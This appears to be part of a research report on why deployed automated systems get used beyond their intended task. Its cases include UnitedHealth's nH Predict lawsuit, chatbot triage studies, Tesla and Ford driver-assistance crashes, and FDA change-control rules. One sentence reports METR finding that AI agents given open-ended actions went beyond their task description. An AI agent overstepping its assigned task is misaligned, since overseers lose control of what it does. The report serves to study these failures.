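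UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program as a planning aid that estimates how far patients will recover and what help they will need at home, so that staff can arrange equipment or carers in time. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve more days of care, but only physicians may refuse them. The company says physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program.

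Patients and their families, however, allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 that the company let the program's estimates replace physicians' judgement and threatened to fire employees who did not follow them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the program projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an employee's average instead of each patient, other patients would have to leave earlier than projected to offset one patient's extra week.

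No court has decided whether the company used the program to refuse care. But by the company's own account, care coordinators use the program's estimate to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. The estimate therefore does more than help with planning, because it can affect how soon someone asks whether cover should end.

To end cover, an insurer needs evidence that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. The length of other patients' stays can't provide that, since many people need more time than average. Past stays may also partly reflect what insurers were willing to pay for. The care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a similar flaw.

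Investigators have found high refusal rates, but haven't shown that nH Predict caused them. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. These figures cover requests for advance approval, whereas the lawsuit is also about ending care that has already begun. The report called its data troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible.

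In July 2026 two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the company about newer government figures from June 2024. The company had refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers refused an average of 41%. When patients appealed its refusals of nursing-facility admission, it reversed 99.7% of them. These figures are strong evidence of a problem, but poor evidence that nH Predict caused it. The company says it doesn't use the program for inpatient rehabilitation, and that care coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023. If this is true, something else explains the refusals.

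The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is also weaker than it sounds. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure comes from the lawsuit and is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is about two appeals per 1,000 refusals, and very little can be inferred from them about the other 998. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, although many patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to try.

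The harm to patients could be severe, but its cause is disputed. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the program caused the insurer's refusal to cover more, and that other patients got worse or died after losing coverage.

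In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two claims based on the insurance contract continue. The contract said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the case is partly about whether the company kept a written promise about who reviews a system's output.

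In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how the program works and whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions, but not the program's source code (*Order*, 2026). The two sides have since argued over the filed-rate doctrine, a late defence against the claim that members overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

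### Chatbots as a first stop for medical triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people understand their health information. At the time, it said more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. It also said the new product supports medical care without replacing it and is not for diagnosis or treatment. But people with symptoms often want to know whether they need a doctor, and how soon.

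In one of two studies of chatbots' medical advice published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor in a day or two. In borderline cases, its recommendations were also much more likely to change when the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms.

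The 52% figure depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. A test with more strokes and fewer cases of ketoacidosis would have produced a lower number. The system also had to choose a level of urgency for each written case, whereas in an ordinary conversation it could ask questions or explain which signs mean someone should go to hospital.

The other study, by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, looked at how people use the advice. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant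 condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than participants without the models.

Participants in the Oxford study often left out important details, and they sometimes failed to pick out the correct suggestion from a model's reply. Developers who relied on exam scores lacked this evidence, because an exam question already contains the details a patient might not think to mention. The study used models from 2024. Current models are much more capable and may be better at asking for missing details, but only a new study with ordinary users would show how much this helps.

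Neither study counted real patients who came to harm. The FDA's later discussion paper left the rules for general chatbots as they were.

### Why the use expanded

In the stroke and policing cases, people skipped the check that was supposed to follow the output. This is easy to do because skipping it usually has no visible bad result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a blockage, and the software has a sensitivity of 59.4% and a specificity of 97.9%. It will send no alert for about 922 scans, and 881 of these will show no blockage. A specialist who takes the lack of an alert to mean there is no blockage will be right about 96% of the time, but will miss 41 of the 100 patients who have one. Experiments on reliance may not capture this habit, because they test how people respond to advice they have just seen and the habit may take months to form.

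In sentencing, an institution attached a new consequence to an existing output. The allegations about nH Predict fit the same pattern, as does the use of SCHUFA's scores. This takes very little effort because the number is already in the file. It is also easy to miss, since a software update might prompt new testing but a change in office procedure usually won't.

A seller can also widen its claims. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis, but the product invites people to upload their medical records, which encourages them to ask what is wrong with them. ProPublica reported that the developer of COMPAS did not design the program for sentencing but gradually softened his view on whether courts could use it.

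Finally, the population or conditions can change while the task appears to stay the same. Wisconsin compared its offenders with a national sample, and drivers have used driver assistance on roads it wasn't built for. Facial recognition searches a different population whenever police add photographs to the database. If the database in the earlier example grew from 10 million faces to 50 million, a search would find about 50 innocent lookalikes instead of 10, even if the software and the officers' instructions stayed the same.

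### Could anyone have foreseen it, and would a narrower output have helped?

| Case | Earlier warning | Effect of a narrower output |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke alerts | The FDA named this risk in 2018 | Little, because the software already sends only one kind of message |
| Face matches | The state police printed a warning on the report | Some, if the software returned nothing for poor images |
| COMPAS | The report warned against this use | Large, if judges saw only treatment needs and no risk score |
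| nH Predict (alleged) | The contract promised decisions by clinical staff | Some, if staff saw care needs but no number of days |
| Chatbots | OpenAI said the product was not for diagnosis | Large, but only by refusing many useful questions |

All five uses were foreseeable, since someone had written down the intended limit beforehand. The warnings may have stopped some people, which would leave no record, but they didn't stop everyone. They also did more to protect the organisations that wrote them than the people who were later harmed, because an organisation can point to its warning when something goes wrong.

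A narrower output would have helped least with stroke alerts, because the software already sends only a notification. The problem is that people mistake a missing alert for a negative result. Adding the outputs "scan not analysed" and "this artery not covered" would make that mistake harder to make.

An output can also be too precise for its task. If nH Predict gave a range such as "14 to 30 days", staff could still plan a patient's discharge, but a manager could hardly demand that stays match it to within 1%. A face search could return several candidates without ranking them, which would remind officers that most of the candidates must be innocent. But an unranked list might also lead officers to question more innocent people, so a police department would need to test it first.

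Restricting who saw the COMPAS risk score would probably have been more effective than the Wisconsin court's five warnings. A judge who reads the warnings still sees the score, which can draw attention away from them. A corrections department can use the score to plan supervision after sentencing without showing it to the judge.

### When use beyond the label helps

Strict limits can also do harm by withholding something useful. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported on Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man charged with vehicular homicide. He said he had been the passenger in the car, but he couldn't find the stranger who had pulled him out of it. His lawyer got access to Clearview AI, a face-search tool that had been sold mainly to police, and used it to identify the stranger from police video. The stranger confirmed Conlyn's account, and prosecutors dropped the charge. A rule that only police may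 use the tool would have kept him from finding his witness.

The lawyer used the uncertain match well by treating it as a lead and relying on the stranger's testimony for evidence. A wrong match would have wasted only a phone call. The police in Detroit used the same kind of output to justify an arrest.

Medicine offers better evidence on use beyond the label. Doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions that regulators haven't approved them for, and some of these uses are standard treatment. In a 2016 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues followed 46,021 patients in Quebec. Side effects were 44% more common with unapproved uses overall, but when strong scientific evidence supported the unapproved use, the rate was about the same as for approved uses. The lack of evidence seems to have mattered more than the lack of approval, although patients who received drugs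 for unapproved uses may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The same could be true of AI systems. A stroke product may correctly alert a specialist to a blockage in an artery outside its stated range, and it would be foolish to ignore the alert for that reason. Such an alert only draws extra attention to the artery, though some will be false alarms. Treating the lack of an alert there as a negative result needs much stronger evidence, because it means the artery gets less attention.

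The Wisconsin court drew a similar distinction when it approved using COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. An offender whom a judge would otherwise have imprisoned can only gain from this use, though a mistaken "low risk" rating could endanger other people. The practice also becomes unfair if judges start to treat everyone without a low score as a candidate for prison.

The strongest argument against strict limits on chatbots is that many people have no doctor to ask. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home may go to hospital because a chatbot told them to, and a chatbot that refused every question about symptoms could not help in this way. The Oxford study gives this argument only modest support, because its participants chose the right level of care no more often with a chatbot than without one. But they could all use other sources of information, so the result is weak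 evidence about people who have no other source.

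## What keeps a deployed system within its defined task?

A written limit often fails to keep people from using a system beyond its task, but makers and buyers can also use stronger measures. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, the main measures are:

1. a sentence in the manual;
2. a warning on the screen during use;
3. training for users, and audits of what they do;
4. a check that rejects unsuitable inputs;
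5. an interface that can give only the permitted outputs;
6. an automatic return to the usual pathway when something goes wrong.

The first three depend on people's cooperation. The other three run in software, so they still work when someone is tired or in a hurry, but they can enforce a limit only if the software can detect when it is crossed. Some of the best evidence comes from driving, because cars often record what the driver and the software did just before a crash.

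### The operational design domain

The operational design domain of an automated driving function is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as road type, speed, weather and light.

Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are partial automation systems that steer and control the car's speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the steering part of Autopilot is intended for controlled-access highways, which have ramps and no crossing traffic, unless the driver is using a separate city-streets feature. Tesla largely relied on drivers to use it only on the intended roads, whereas Ford uses a map to restrict where its hands-free mode works.

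The table compares the two, using *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

| | Autopilot, in the crashes the NTSB investigated | BlueCruise with hands on the wheel | BlueCruise hands-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is meant to work | Controlled-access highways | Most roads with clear lane markings | Approved, mapped highways |
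| What keeps it there | The driver | Software that looks for lane markings | Software that checks a map |
| How it checks the driver | Force on the steering wheel | Force on the wheel and a camera | A camera |

The NTSB has wanted carmakers to confine automation to the conditions it was designed for since investigating a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla driver died when his car hit a truck. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The NTSB listed the operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is designed for, among the safety issues in the case. It recommended that six carmakers build in safeguards to stop drivers from using partial automation outside that domain, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* repeats this. Four years later, its chair complained that Tesla had not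 responded, according to TTNews' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

### Instructions and warnings

Stating a limit in the manual can stop people from exceeding it if they don't already know about it and are willing to follow it. Tesla's instructions made the driver responsible at all times, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has examined how well this worked.

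NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It set aside 489 for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function, apparently by accident. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part.

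NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 70 miles per hour to travel more than 150 metres. The drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for paying attention.

The pattern in these counts doesn't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that police report. NHTSA also grouped the crashes by how they happened rather than by type of road, so the counts don't show how many a map like Ford's would have prevented.

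In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the US, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers used the steering function off controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not confine the function to those highways. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

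That figure shows that Tesla delivered the update, but not whether it worked. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 after 20 further crashes (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily turn it off. The Associated Press (2024) reported that investigators also couldn't find a difference between the attention warnings before and after the update.

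Warnings on the screen reach people at the right moment, but the effect can be brief. In 2024 two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The San Antonio driver had received warnings to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver received one 26 seconds before. The NTSB also cites a study in which drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel triggered a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

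A warning that the model itself has to write can also disappear when the maker updates the model. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, checked chatbots' answers to medical questions for a disclaimer, such as a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor. The share with one fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to about 1% for models from 2025. This drop doesn't show that patients came to more harm, since newer models also give better answers and many people ignore disclaimers. A maker that considers the warning necessary can have the app display it instead of relying on the model to write it.

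### Training and audit

Training can correct a misunderstanding, but the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the two Ford crashes or in its earlier Tesla cases. Experience may even increase the risk, because a driver who has seen the system handle hundreds of miles without incident has good reason to expect it to handle the next one.

Audits can find the people who ignore their training if the system keeps the right records. Ford's main recording unit captured nothing of the San Antonio crash, and the data the car sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before it. For the Philadelphia crash, the unit kept only the last two seconds. The NTSB needed Ford's help to establish that both cars were in hands-free mode. A hospital has the same problem if its records show that a doctor signed a report but not whether the doctor opened the images.

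### Checks on inputs

An input check can stop a system from working on cases outside its domain. Ford's map does this by limiting the system to certain roads, and the NTSB praised it because it doesn't rely on the driver's compliance. Both fatal crashes happened on roads that the map allowed, so they are not evidence that the map failed. They also don't show how many crashes the map has prevented.

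The crashes do show that an enforced domain can be too wide. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour, because false alarms could make the car brake suddenly for a sign or a bridge. But it allowed hands-free driving at up to 80, so the domain included speeds at which the car depended almost entirely on the driver to notice a stopped vehicle. Both cars were travelling at more than 70, and their separate emergency braking systems didn't react either.

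The check on the driver also had gaps. The camera system gave a warning after the driver looked away for five seconds, but even a very short glance at the road restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked ahead three times, for a total of one second. The Philadelphia driver was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position, the camera system recorded the person as watching the road.

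Checking visibility is harder than checking a map. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is also partial automation despite its name. It relies entirely on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog degrades their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later version might have made a difference in three of the nine. One likely weakness is that the software has to judge the cameras' view from their own images, whereas Ford's map exists before the trip begins.

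NHTSA upgraded this investigation in March 2026, and in July it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). According to Electrek, a separate investigation covers 58 incidents in which FSD allegedly broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. Shepardson reported for Reuters that three NHTSA investigations of Ford's BlueCruise were pending when the NTSB published its findings. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described new federal filings, though a report that a system was on doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

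### Restricted outputs

A restricted interface, like constrained decoding for language models, blocks every output that isn't on a permitted list, but the permitted outputs can still be wrong. The design guarantees that unlisted outputs are blocked, so testers only have to confirm that the software implements the design correctly.

The list also has to be strict enough. Ford's speed-limiting feature lets the driver set a speed up to 20 miles per hour above the limit, and BlueCruise works with the feature switched off. In Philadelphia the limit was 45 and the car was doing about 72. If the feature had been on, it could still have allowed 65. The NTSB recommended that Ford use tighter tolerances suited to the road and the system's abilities, and require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is.

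A system that can take many kinds of action has no short list of permitted actions to enforce. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that a task description alone had not kept AI agents within their task in a test where they could take open-ended actions.

### Automatic return to the usual pathway

The strongest measure stops the system from acting when the conditions for its use no longer hold. This limits the harm from problems that the other measures miss, but only if the usual pathway is ready to take over.

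Driving systems usually rely on a driver who may not be paying attention. In 111 Autopilot crashes, the steering function had been accidentally switched off while cruise control kept the car moving, and the driver may not have noticed the change. Of the 55 crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the switch-off.

Medicine usually allows more time than driving for a person to take over. If Vara's monitoring system returns a screening site to full reading, the mammograms can wait for a radiologist. Automatically handing work back to people is therefore likely to work better in mammogram screening than in a car at 70 miles per hour.

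### Planned changes

An update can also take a system outside its defined task. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it sent the software for detecting poor visibility to cars people already owned. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they don't need NHTSA's approval before such an update.

Medical devices face stricter rules. A maker whose device was cleared through the 510(k) route normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. For AI, this could mean a new application each time a model is retrained. Congress therefore added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section lets a maker agree on changes with the FDA in advance.

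The agreement is called a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, it has three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model for a new scanner;
2. a protocol for making and testing each change, with the results it must achieve;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control those risks.

The maker can then make these changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. If an update fails its tests, the maker can't release it under the plan. The law also prevents other companies from using the updated version as a predicate, so they must compare their products with the version the FDA originally reviewed.

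A maker can't use a plan to give a device a new intended use. Suppose the maker sells the test in the running example for sorting a queue. A plan could cover retraining it for new equipment or moving the threshold within set limits, but not letting the software clear unflagged people without a doctor. Even if the model and threshold stayed the same, a negative result would then end the search for illness. Other changes are harder to classify. Extending the test to children might keep the same general purpose, but it would need evidence from children, and the FDA might want a new application.

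### An assurance argument for clearing cases

The test in the running example misses 10 of every 100 ill people, which is too many for a tool that clears cases on its own. Suppose the maker lowers the threshold until sensitivity rises to 99% and specificity falls to 40%. Of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, the test would then clear 3,961, including one who is ill. Doctors would read the other 6,039 cases.

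The main claim is that clearing these people adds at most two missed patients per 10,000 people tested, and that this is acceptable. This claim depends on six smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The people and inputs resemble those in the study | A comparison of patients and equipment; tests showing that the input check rejects unsuitable cases | A new clinic, patient group or type of equipment |
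| 2. The test clears fewer than 2% of ill people | A study in which it clears at most 6 of 600 ill people, identified by long follow-up | A new model or threshold that has not passed the same test |
| 3. Two extra missed patients are an acceptable price for about 4,000 fewer readings | A recorded decision by the programme's leaders and patients, based on the harm of a late diagnosis | A new treatment that makes early diagnosis more valuable |
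| 4. Doctors read all other cases as well as before | Their measured accuracy on these cases while the software is running | A backlog above a set limit, or a fall in accuracy |
| 5. A case without a valid result goes to a doctor | Tests with missing data and broken connections | A change to the connected computer systems |
| 6. The programme would notice a failure and could return to full reading | Regular tests on known cases; a rehearsal of the return | Too few doctors to read all 10,000 cases |

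The second claim needs the largest study. At a prevalence of 1%, a study must test about 60,000 people to find 600 who are ill. Even if the true miss rate were 1%, the test would pass only about six times in ten, so a careful maker would plan a larger study. The claim is cautious in one respect, because it counts every ill person the test clears as an extra miss, although doctors would have missed some of them too.

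The sixth claim may be the hardest to support. If sensitivity fell from 99% to 95%, the software would clear five ill people per 10,000 instead of one. Doctors who checked a random sample of 200 cleared cases would have only about a one in five chance of finding any of them. Running the software on 200 known ill people would be more informative, since it should clear about 10 of them instead of 2. But these people have to come from somewhere that doesn't use the software to clear cases, because most of the ill people this programme finds are ones the software flagged, and testing on them would make the software look better than it is.

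### The same test sorting a queue

If the test only sorts the queue, the maker can return to the original threshold, at which the test flags 10.8% of people and catches 90% of the ill. Claims 2 and 3 are no longer needed, because the average ill person gains time as long as the sensitivity exceeds the share of people flagged, and 90% is far above 10.8%. Claim 5 becomes less demanding, because a case without a result can keep its ordinary place in the queue. Claim 6 becomes easier to support, because doctors read every case and can discover the software's mistakes. Claim 1 still matters, but a mismatch now delays the reading of a case instead of leaving it unread.

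Claim 4 has to cover all 10,000 cases, and three new claims appear.

| New claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors reach flagged patients sooner than in the order they used before | Waiting times with and without sorting | A rise in the number of flags, or a better manual order |
| No ill person whom the software misses waits longer than a set limit | Waiting times for missed patients, including on the busiest days | A longer queue than any in the test |
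| Doctors don't treat unflagged people as healthy | The number of ill people they find in the unflagged group, with and without sorting | A sharp fall in that number, or a policy of leaving these cases unread |

The argument now depends mostly on the last claim, which a programme can monitor. If the programme tests 50,000 people a year, about 50 ill people will be in the unflagged group. Doctors used to find eight in ten of such people, so they should find about 40. If they find only 20, they have probably begun to treat the absence of a flag as a negative result, and the programme is in effect clearing cases with a test that misses a tenth of ill people.
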